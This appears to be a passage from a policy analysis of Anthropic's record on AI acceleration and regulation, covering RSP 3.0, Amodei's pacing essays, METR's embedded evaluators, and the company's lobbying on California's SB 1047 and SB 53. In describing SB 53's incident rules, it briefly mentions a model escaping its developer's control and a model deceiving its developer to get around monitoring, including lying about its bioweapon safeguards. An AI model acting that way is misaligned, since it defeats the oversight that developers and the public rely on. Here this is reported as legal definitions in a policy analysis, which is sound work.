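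Karnofsky's claim that someone else would build frontier AI fits the record since 2024 fairly well. OpenAI overtook each of Anthropic's three record-setting models within three months, and other companies led for most of the period. If Anthropic had never released a model, customers would probably still have had systems about as good as Claude, at most a few months later.

The claim fits the years before Anthropic much less well. According to Hao, Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand of Nvidia's most powerful chips when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. Many people at OpenAI doubted it would work and some wanted to go more gradually, but Amodei insisted. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Jeff Dean, then the head of Google Research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model. Google's leaders didn't adopt the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them more than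 two years later. Meta's leaders showed little interest when their researchers asked for similar resources.

Hao concludes that other companies and investors held back from spending huge sums on scaling until after ChatGPT. If she is right, a few determined people brought the technology forward, perhaps by years. But they did so at OpenAI, so this counts against Anthropic's founders more than against the company. Such a speedup would also be hard to repeat, because once the industry knew that larger models worked, removing one developer would have made much less difference.

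Even now, the argument that "it would happen anyway" is weaker than it seems. Suppose three companies are racing, and any two would keep up nearly the same pace without the third. Each can truthfully say that its departure would change little, but it doesn't follow that the three together have little effect. If all three accept the argument, nobody slows down. The argument is also weaker for any advance that rivals don't know how to copy, as McCandlish implied when he explained METR's redactions.

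The argument also applies to slowing down. If rivals would quickly fill the gap, Anthropic would reduce the danger only slightly by pausing alone.

### From a promise to pause to a call for pacing

Anthropic changed its own policy in line with this reasoning. Under earlier versions of the RSP, it had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. RSP 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

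The new condition is sensible if pausing alone would just hand the lead to a more careless developer. But it makes the policy much less likely to slow Anthropic down. On Epoch's index, Anthropic's record-setting models have beaten the previous best by at most 1.2 points, so the company could often say that its lead wasn't significant. The original pledge also had some value as an example, because it showed other developers and lawmakers that at least one company thought stopping was possible.

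After giving up its promise to stop alone, Anthropic began asking for a slowdown that would include its competitors. In July it endorsed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and on 12 September Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted the industry to go slowly enough to deal with the risks. In a follow-up essay in November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly for the reasons he had given the Senate in 2023 and partly because he thinks safe development is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

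The September essay proposed three steps. Companies would bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders with the kind of access employees have. Democratic governments and the industry would work together to govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Vonk points out that only the first step was a commitment, and the other two were requests to everyone else.

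| Measure | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, by its own promise; other developers if they choose | Anthropic has begun working with METR's staff |
| Joint control of the pace of AI | Democratic governments and the industry | Amodei has proposed principles for a US law |
| Cooperation with China | The US and Chinese governments | The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline |
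| White House accord | The companies that signed, voluntarily | Signed on 29 September |
| Delay to Anthropic's next flagship model | Anthropic | Postponed from November to January |

### What Anthropic did about its own promise

Anthropic acted on its commitment within weeks. It agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic's staff may share almost anything with them except users' data, legal material and details of the models' architecture. METR will publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices. Anthropic can't forbid publication, but it can ask METR to black out information in predefined categories.

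Evaluators must be independent of Anthropic, so they cannot own its shares or take its funding. The company has also approached other organisations, including the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and will divide evaluators into three tiers with different access and publication rights. OpenAI has said it will let outsiders evaluate its models too, as Amodei's idea of a Race to the Top would predict.

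All this gives the public a much better chance of learning about a danger before a disaster, but it doesn't itself slow anything down. METR's November report, which came from a separate project that began before the commitment, shows the limits of access. METR could report that Anthropic was moving twice as fast as a year earlier, but it was up to the company or a government to act.

### What waits on others

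On 29 September, President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which extended part of this approach to the rest of the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could carry out all of these measures and still train models as fast as before.

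Amodei compared the accord to his own proposal for evaluators, writing that it "advocated similar steps across the industry." The accord came 17 days after his essay, and he may well deserve some credit for it. But that summer's safety incidents had already put pressure on the companies and the White House, so the timing alone doesn't show that the accord depended on his essay.

Cooperation with China has also made some progress. Amodei praised the White House for taking steps toward a hotline that the two countries could use to report AI incidents. A hotline might stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it wouldn't commit either government to slower development.

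The proposal to govern the pace of AI addresses acceleration most directly, but it had made the least progress. Anthropic was partly responsible, since the draft federal bill that leaked in October contained no pacing measures. Amodei's essay of 30 November went further. Two of his five principles for legislation concern speed. One calls for limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors, and the other calls for pacing the frontier as a whole. According to UA.News, he said that only a law could ensure wide compliance among companies. He called his proposal an early outline, and as of early December Congress had passed no such law.

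OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Such limits might prove useful, but they wouldn't by themselves restrict how quickly companies could approach them.

### The six-week delay

In the same November essay, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. He said he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on security by January. UA.News reports that no safety incident prompted it.

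The company also moved dozens of engineers from work on capabilities to compliance, safety and monitoring, with more than a hundred other employees to follow. It began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal, and fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems. These changes take up Anthropic's staff and resources whether or not anybody else follows, so they seem better evidence of its sincerity than the accord.

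It is less clear how much the delay slows AI. Six weeks is slightly longer than Claude 3 Opus's lead over its rivals and about half as long as Claude Fable 5's. Amodei acknowledges that smaller experiments are continuing and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time. If the postponed model would have taken the lead, and OpenAI and Google don't speed up in the meantime, the best publicly available models might reach that level several weeks later because of the delay. If one of them releases an equally good model first, the main effect will be that Anthropic loses customers, though it will also have more time to make its own model safe.

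## California's SB 1047, 2024

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, about six months after Amodei asked the US Senate for mandatory safety tests. The bill proposed a version of this requirement in Anthropic's home state, so the company's response shows how it used its influence when a strict law was a real possibility.

### What the bill required

SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations if the computing power cost over $100 million. It also covered versions of those models retrained on a large scale. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noted in June that no model this advanced was yet known to exist.

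Wiener wanted to prevent what the bill called critical harms. These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They also included harm on that scale from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Anthropic responded to the 3 July version of the bill. Before training a covered model, that version required a developer to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a "safety and security protocol", a plan for testing models and preventing catastrophic harm. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and specify the tests and results that would show this. After training,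 the developer had to assess the model and add safeguards, and could not release it if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, certify its compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and, from 2028, hire an outside auditor to check that compliance.

A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would receive these documents and issue guidance. Cloud companies would have to check the identity and intentions of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster for researchers.

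The state attorney general could sue over any breach. From 2026, a court could fine a developer up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later breaches, even if nobody had been hurt. This power to penalise or stop unsafe conduct before it causes harm is called pre-harm enforcement. A court could order a developer to change, shut down or delete a model only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

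The Assembly committee stressed that the bill did not create a licensing system, since developers would test their own models and decide whether to release them. It called such risk assessments "the bare minimum that Californians should expect" from the industry. The state Senate had already passed the bill 32 to 1, but the California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade groups opposed it.

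### Anthropic's letter of 23 July

On 23 July, Hank Dempsey, who led Anthropic's state and local policy work, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The committee had to approve the bill before the full Assembly could vote on it. In the letter, headed "Support if amended", Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as it stood but agreed with its "safety core". This meant that frontier companies should have a safety protocol, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work. Anthropic also wrote that the private sector lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It said its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which resembled the protocols in the bill, had proved a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model. This was useful to Wiener because opponents were calling the bill unworkable.

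Anthropic objected mainly to enforcement before any harm had occurred. It argued that nobody yet knew the best way to prevent an AI catastrophe. Its own leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy, and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic warned that a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models might impose useless or harmful rules.

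Anthropic therefore proposed its deterrence model, under which companies would have to publish a protocol but the state would have no say over its contents. A developer whose poor protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Dempsey compared this with a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts rightly don't blame the laptop's maker, who can't prevent such use, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help. This was a substantial offer, because Anthropic would be liable too.

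The letter set out six main changes and nine that Anthropic called minor. Anthropic promised to support the bill if legislators made all of them. If they made only some, it wrote, "we may or may not support the bill."

### What the August amendments changed

The Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August with many amendments. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) reported that lawmakers had accepted proposals from Anthropic and others. Nathan Calvin, who then worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, went through each change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The Assembly amended the text again on 19 and 22 August, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

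The table compares the bill's 3 July version with the final text the Legislature passed. The first six rows cover Anthropic's main requests.

| Anthropic's request | Text of 3 July | Final August text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing, unpublished or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines for any breach, with or without harm | Fines for breaches of the safety duties only after harm or an imminent threat; court orders possible for any breach | Partly met |
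| After a catastrophe, consider the quality of the protocol when judging whether the developer took reasonable care | Appears only in plans for model jury instructions | One of four factors in judging reasonable care | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | New Division under a five-member board | No Division; an existing agency sets thresholds, guidance and audit rules under a nine-member board | Partly met |
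| Drop the requirement for uniform public prices | Applies to developers and cloud companies | Dropped | Met |
| Drop customer checks by cloud companies | Required | Required | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only if they report false statements about the protocol or failure to follow it | Also protects reports of other safety breaches and of unreasonable risk from any model | Unchanged | Refused |
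| Expect less precise and reproducible testing procedures | Tests set out before training, in enough detail for others to repeat | Tests recorded before release, in enough detail for others to repeat | Partly met |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the developer has finished its own tests | Assessment required before any use | Use for reasonable evaluation exempt | Met |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Compliance certified under penalty of perjury | Removed | Met |
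| Exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from critical harms; drop the catch-all for "other grave harms" | No exclusion; catch-all included | Catch-all kept; safety duties give way if they conflict with a federal contract | Partly met |
| Publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing documents with the Division | Full copy goes to the Division | Redacted copy published and sent to the attorney general; full copy kept until five years after public use ends | Met |
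| Drop whistleblower duties for contractors | Contractors need their own notices and complaints process | Contractors still can't silence or punish staff, but can rely on the developer's process | Partly met |
| Treat a retrained model as new only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Threshold based on computing power alone | Must also cost over $10 million | Partly met |
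| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Court can order deletion | Deletion no longer mentioned, but not ruled out | Partly met |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours | Refused |

### Whether Anthropic got half of what it wanted

Amodei told Governor Newsom in August that the amended bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Samin counted nine requests from Anthropic, of which five were met, three were partly met and one, for a longer reporting deadline, was refused. He accused Anthropic of withholding its support after getting almost everything it had asked for.

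The table shows that legislators met five of Anthropic's 15 requests, partly met seven and refused three. If a partly met request counts as half, Anthropic got 8.5 out of 15, or 57 per cent. Of the six main requests, legislators met two, partly met two and refused two, or 50 per cent on the same scoring. "Halfway" is a fair description by either count.

A more generous reader might say that abolishing the Division, adding the $10 million threshold and no longer mentioning deletion fully met Anthropic's requests. That would make eight requests met and four partly met, or two thirds of the total. But there would still be three refusals, so Samin's count is wrong. Cloud companies still had to check their customers, and whistleblowers could still report a dangerous model even if its developer had broken no rule.

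Counting requests also gives the price schedule as much weight as the state's power to fine developers. Anthropic had called shared liability after a catastrophe the core of its proposal, and it got the clause it wanted on judging protocols and most of what it wanted on fines. Samin is therefore right that Anthropic got more than half of what it wanted on the issues it cared about most.

Legislators restricted fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic would have let the state act against a developer that had no protocol or ignored the one it had, though it didn't say what the penalty should be. Under the final text, the state couldn't fine such a developer until its breach caused harm or an imminent threat. But the harm could be an injury, property damage or theft far short of a catastrophe.

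Other August changes made the bill stricter. Annual audits would begin in 2026 instead of 2028, under binding rules, and developers would have to publish redacted audit reports. The attorney general could seek a court order without showing that a model had already caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Calvin noted that existing California law allows such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so they would still have been hard to get.

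### The letter of 21 August

In the second letter, which Amodei signed, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill was now "substantially improved, to the point where we believe its benefits likely outweigh its costs." The company added that it was not certain of this.

He said the bill would have three benefits. It would require every large developer to adopt a protocol and be honest about it, when some had none and nothing stopped the others from making misleading claims. It would tie a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol. And it would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk, and not only in making their models more powerful. He thought companies like Anthropic could feasibly comply. He also feared that Congress wouldn't act in time, which weakens the argument that a company should hold out for a federal law.

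His remaining worries were mostly about enforcement before any harm had occurred. He thought state guidance, binding audit rules and the attorney general's power to seek court orders might together restore some of the control that Anthropic had wanted to remove. He also said legislators had not addressed customer checks, the 72-hour deadline or whistleblower protection. He was right about the first two but slightly unfair about whistleblower protection, because the amendments had eased the duties on contractors.

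Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill. The July letter's subject line included "SUPPORT IF AMENDED", but the August letter's gave only the bill's number and author. According to Samin, this matters because the governor's staff wouldn't count a letter with no stated position as support. Anthropic had promised support only if it got everything it asked for, so it hadn't broken its word. Still, a company that thinks a bill's benefits likely outweigh its costs has good reason to ask the governor to sign it. Amodei also wrote that the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had been slow to remove unnecessary burdens, which can't have helped persuade Newsom to sign it.

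His timetable is also hard to reconcile with his caution. He wrote that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three. By his own estimates, the stricter rules could come after serious misuse was already possible. He did roughly keep to this timetable, as he came to support mandatory testing less than two years later.

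### The other developers and the vote

Most of Anthropic's main competitors were more hostile to the bill. GZERO Media (2024) listed OpenAI among its critics, and TechYes reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent Wiener a letter in the same week that Amodei wrote to Newsom. According to Stein-Perlman's comparison of the companies, Google opposed the bill unless it was amended, and Meta opposed it. The exception was xAI, whose owner, Elon Musk, supported the bill on X, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

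Even Samin gives Anthropic's August letter some credit for undermining claims that the bill would be a disaster. Other public figures were more forthright. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton called for "legislation with real teeth" in a statement that Senator Scott Wiener's office published in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Nancy Pelosi, the former US House speaker, called the bill "more harmful than helpful".

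The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, by 48 votes to 16 according to FastDemocracy, though Wiener's office announced 49 to 15. The state Senate approved the amended text the next day, with nine votes against.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected to using cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He thought that covering only the most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became equally or more dangerous.

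According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people would use a model, including whether it would make critical decisions, handle sensitive data or work in a high-risk setting. He thought the bill would apply "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. But he did not object to California acting alone, which Legal Dive quoted him as writing "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

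thezvi disputed this reasoning in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. He argued that a government has to make sure a powerful system is safe when its developer builds it. If it restricts only how people may use the system, it has no way to enforce those restrictions on users, let alone on the system itself. This is a strong reply where the danger is a model that helps someone make a weapon, because a person planning mass murder won't respect rules on permitted uses. Newsom's point about small models is a better argument for adding rules for them than for leaving the largest ones without any.

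Newsom may also have had reasons he didn't state. Gluck (2024) noted in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that the veto came amid "staunch resistance" from many in Silicon Valley. The bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of the number needed to override the veto.

### Whether Anthropic tried to gut the bill

In Samuel's Vox article, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that Anthropic had proposed amendments touching on the responsibilities of every committee in the legislature, which would give each committee another chance to kill the bill. He called this "a cynical procedural move". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the bill as it then stood could harm America's competitive position in AI, and that the company wanted the bill to focus on frontier safety and adapt to a changing technology. The spokesperson explained why Anthropic wanted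 amendments but didn't answer the complaint about procedure.

Anthropic's requests did cover a wide range of subjects, including labour law, cloud computing and liability. But most of them would have removed or narrowed provisions, and Anthropic sent them to the committee whose approval the bill needed next. The outcome Tegmark feared didn't happen either, since the full Assembly passed the bill 13 days after the Appropriations Committee did. Without evidence of what Anthropic's lobbyists said in private, his account of their motive remains a suspicion.

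Tegmark also said that preventing enforcement until after a catastrophe was "like banning the FDA from requiring clinical trials". The comparison is right about timing, since Anthropic did want to stop California from suing a developer merely because its tests were inadequate. But it exaggerates what California would have lost, because SB 1047 never gave officials the power to approve or reject a model, as the FDA can with a drug. Anthropic would reply that drug regulators know what a good trial looks like, whereas AI safety tests were still experimental.

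That reply is awkward for Amodei. The July letter cited his Senate testimony to show that dangerous capabilities were probably coming soon, but it left out his request for compulsory tests. The bill included a weaker version of what he had requested.

Liability after the event also works badly for the worst disasters. A developer worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it a reason to prevent such damage. If it caused $400 billion of damage, it would go bankrupt and other people would bear most of the loss, so the threat is far too weak to prevent harm on that scale. If an AI system killed everyone, no one could sue. Anthropic told legislators that it took catastrophic risk very seriously, but its proposal was weakest against the largest catastrophes. In the August letter, Anthropic suggested other incentives, such as insurance rules or private regulators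 with a stake in preventing catastrophe, but these ideas came after the main amendments.

### Samin's claims and the letters

Samin's account of SB 1047 includes several claims that anyone can check against Anthropic's letters, and some of them are wrong:

- He says Anthropic opposed requiring companies to develop protocols. In fact it asked for every developer of a covered model to be "required to establish and publish" one. It opposed letting the state decide what the protocol should contain.
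- He says it opposed all pre-harm enforcement, even audits of whether companies followed their own protocols. The July letter kept enforcement for missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks, and didn't mention audits.
- He says it wanted to remove the bill's whistleblower protections. It asked to narrow them, and said it did not want to limit the protections that already existed in California's Labor Code.

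His underlying worry about whistleblowers is still reasonable. Suppose a company follows its protocol, but an engineer finds a danger the protocol missed. Anthropic's version of the bill would no longer have protected the engineer for telling the attorney general. Anthropic feared that broad protection would encourage people to leak trade secrets over matters unrelated to catastrophic risk. But it could have met that concern by asking for a clause limited to catastrophic risk, which would still have protected the engineer.

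Samin also says Anthropic lobbied against customer checks because they would burden Amazon, a major cloud company and one of Anthropic's largest investors. Anthropic said the checks duplicated federal requirements and had nothing to do with developers' safety. Amazon would have had to carry out the checks, but nobody has published evidence that it influenced Anthropic's request. Anthropic's reason isn't very convincing either, since a state rule that copies a federal one is still useful if the federal government drops its version.

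Samin claims that Anthropic tried to kill the bill, and that it treated the bill better than its competitors did only because its own staff pushed back. These are two of his most serious claims, and both are unverified. He says Anthropic's leaders first told employees that a patchwork of state laws would be terrible and that the company should push only for federal legislation, and that the letter asking for amendments came after staff objected. He names no sources for this, and defenders of the company have denied both claims without publishing evidence. The letters don't show what happened inside Anthropic, but the company would have been unlikely to tell the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs if it wanted a veto.

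### Whether a weaker bill was more likely to pass

Anthropic's defenders say that SB 1047 was too strong to become law, and that the company was seeking a weaker version that could. This may be a good reason to weaken a bill, depending on how much the concessions improve its chances. If the amendments halved the protection that SB 1047 offered, they would have had to double its chance of becoming law to keep the expected protection the same.

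The changes may have helped the bill pass the Assembly. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported on 16 August that some people thought the changes weakened the bill but made the Assembly more likely to pass it. The bill got 48 votes and needed 41, so a stronger version would have failed if it had lost eight of those votes. But the earlier version had passed the state Senate almost unanimously, and nobody has shown that it would have failed in the Assembly.

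The amendments did not address the objections Newsom later gave. The $100 million threshold was in the July bill, Anthropic's proposal and the final text. Anthropic had defended it because it spared smaller companies, while Newsom thought it left dangerous small models unregulated. Anthropic can't be blamed for failing to foresee his objection, but the concessions it sought won no visible goodwill from him. Opponents such as OpenAI and Pelosi also continued to oppose the bill after legislators made those concessions.

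### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic changed the text of SB 1047 considerably, but it was not the only cause of the amendments. In *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024), Wiener said he had addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". According to the Assembly committee's June analysis, Wiener had already agreed to work on the enforcement and whistleblower provisions a month before Anthropic sent its letter. Some of those changes would probably have happened without the company. The new rule on reasonable care and the longer list of technical corrections follow Anthropic's requests more closely, so the company probably deserves more of the credit or blame for them.

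Anthropic's advocacy on SB 1047 did not change the law, because the bill never took effect, so its results do nothing to offset the company's contribution to AI capabilities. Judged instead by what Anthropic could reasonably have expected at the time, its July requests would have removed protections from the bill, while its August letter slightly improved the bill's chances. Which effect was larger depends on how likely the July version was to become law, which nobody knows.

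Anthropic's decision not to endorse the final bill may have mattered more than any amendment. After the veto, Newsom set up a working group that led to a narrower successor, SB 53. Anthropic endorsed that bill, and KQED thought the endorsement might help persuade Newsom to sign it. If a frontier developer's endorsement has that kind of influence, Anthropic also had some in September 2024, and it used little of it to support SB 1047, even though it thought the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

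## SB 53 and the state laws that followed, 2025–2026

SB 53 is the best evidence in favor of Anthropic's state lobbying, because the company endorsed the bill and Newsom signed it. Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, just over three months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and later amended it to reflect the recommendations of Newsom's working group. It keeps what Anthropic had called the "safety core" of SB 1047, the requirement that developers publish an honest safety plan.

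### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Each large developer must publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover models that the company uses only internally. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents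 in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. Whenever a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. About every three months, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models.

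Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
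- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

*WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, called the rule on deception a world first. It gave the example of a developer who catches a model lying about how well its safeguards against bioweapons work.

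The law also bars companies from silencing or punishing safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that this leaves out thousands of junior employees, freelancers and temporary staff. That is a fair criticism of the new protections, but California's older whistleblower law still protects other employees who report that their company has broken SB 53.

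The law's fines apply only to large developers and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for them, but safety staff can bring their own lawsuits if a company breaks the whistleblower rules.

### Whether companies have a reason to write good plans

In its August 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic named three essential elements of a good law: transparency about safety plans, incentives that make the plans effective, and little collateral damage. SB 53 clearly provides transparency, and its revenue threshold does much to limit collateral damage, but it is much more doubtful that the law provides the incentives.

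| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as enacted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main safety duty | Take reasonable care; don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a plan and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10 per cent of the cost of the training computation, then 30 per cent | $1 million per violation |
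| When the state can fine a developer for ignoring its plan | After harm or an imminent threat | At any time |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Required | None |

SB 53 is the stricter of the two on one point, because it lets California fine a company for ignoring its own framework before anyone is harmed. This is close to the pre-harm enforcement that Anthropic was willing to accept in July 2024.

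But a company can avoid such fines by promising very little. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer with a demanding plan therefore runs more legal risk than one with a vague plan. The maximum fine of $1 million is also small for Anthropic, which by July 2026 reportedly had enough revenue to bring in that amount about every eight minutes. SB 1047's maximum fine for a first breach would have been at least $10 million, because the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train.

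In 2024 Anthropic wanted developers to share liability for catastrophes that their poor safety plans had contributed to. SB 53 leaves that out, and Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed that the bill created no new liability for harm. Journalists, customers and prospective employees can now compare companies' plans, and a plaintiff in an ordinary negligence case might use one as evidence. This gives developers a real incentive to write good plans, but a much weaker one than shared liability would.

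### What Anthropic's endorsement could have changed

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025. By then the bill was almost finished:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces the bill |
| 28 May | The state Senate passes an early version |
| 17 June | Newsom's working group publishes its final report |
| 5 September | Legislators amend the bill for the last time |
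| 8 September | Anthropic endorses it |
| 12 September | The Assembly passes it |
| 13 September | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes |
| 29 September | Newsom signs it |

SB 53's 15-day reporting period matches what Anthropic asked for in 2024, when legislators kept the 72 hours in SB 1047. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 can't have secured the change, because an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shows that the deadline was in the bill before the endorsement. Anthropic's 2024 letter may have influenced Wiener, though nobody has shown where he got the figure. SB 53 also doesn't require cloud companies to check their customers, so Anthropic ended up with two of the three things that legislators had refused it in 2024.

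The September amendments weakened the bill a good deal. Legislators made the changes to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The amendments dropped outside audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower rules and the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. KQED linked to a Politico story that attributed some of the amendments to apparent input from OpenAI and others.

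Anthropic announced its support three days after the bill became weaker. If it had endorsed the bill over the summer, legislators might have found the audits and larger fines harder to drop. Amodei later said the company had argued for a stronger version. That may well be true, but it did so in private. In its endorsement, Anthropic asked for more detail about companies' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. It didn't ask legislators to restore the audits, although Amodei had recommended audits to the US Senate in 2023.

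Anthropic still took a position that most of its industry did not. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, which Anthropic had joined in 2024, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 asking him to align state rules with federal and international ones. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* notes that the letter didn't mention SB 53, so it is better described as pressure against separate state rules than as formal opposition to the bill.

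The endorsement seems unlikely to have changed the votes in the Legislature. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) records 59 votes for the bill in the Assembly, where it needed 41. The final Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Three campaign groups, Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, had sponsored the bill, and a broad coalition of labour and civil society groups supported it.

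Anthropic had more chance of influencing Newsom, who had already vetoed one bill under pressure from the industry. As a large San Francisco developer, Anthropic made it easier for him to sign by calling the bill workable. But his own working group had already recommended transparency about safety practices and a system for reporting incidents, and Anthropic's endorsement quoted the group's slogan, "trust but verify". Vetoing the bill would have meant rejecting advice he had commissioned. If, for illustration, he was already 90 per cent likely to sign, Anthropic could have added at most 10 percentage points to the bill's chance of becoming law, and probably added fewer.

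Anthropic may have influenced SB 53 more through its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, than through its endorsement of the bill. This would be true if other companies copied the policy and legislators then copied those companies. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Karnofsky hoped responsible scaling policies would work this way. But METR was also promoting such policies, so Anthropic can't take all the credit for their spread.

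### What companies have published

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published on 19 December 2025, covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

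Anthropic said the law would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as models grew more capable or competition intensified. But it also said it would use the new framework to comply with the law and keep the RSP as a voluntary policy that might go further than the law.

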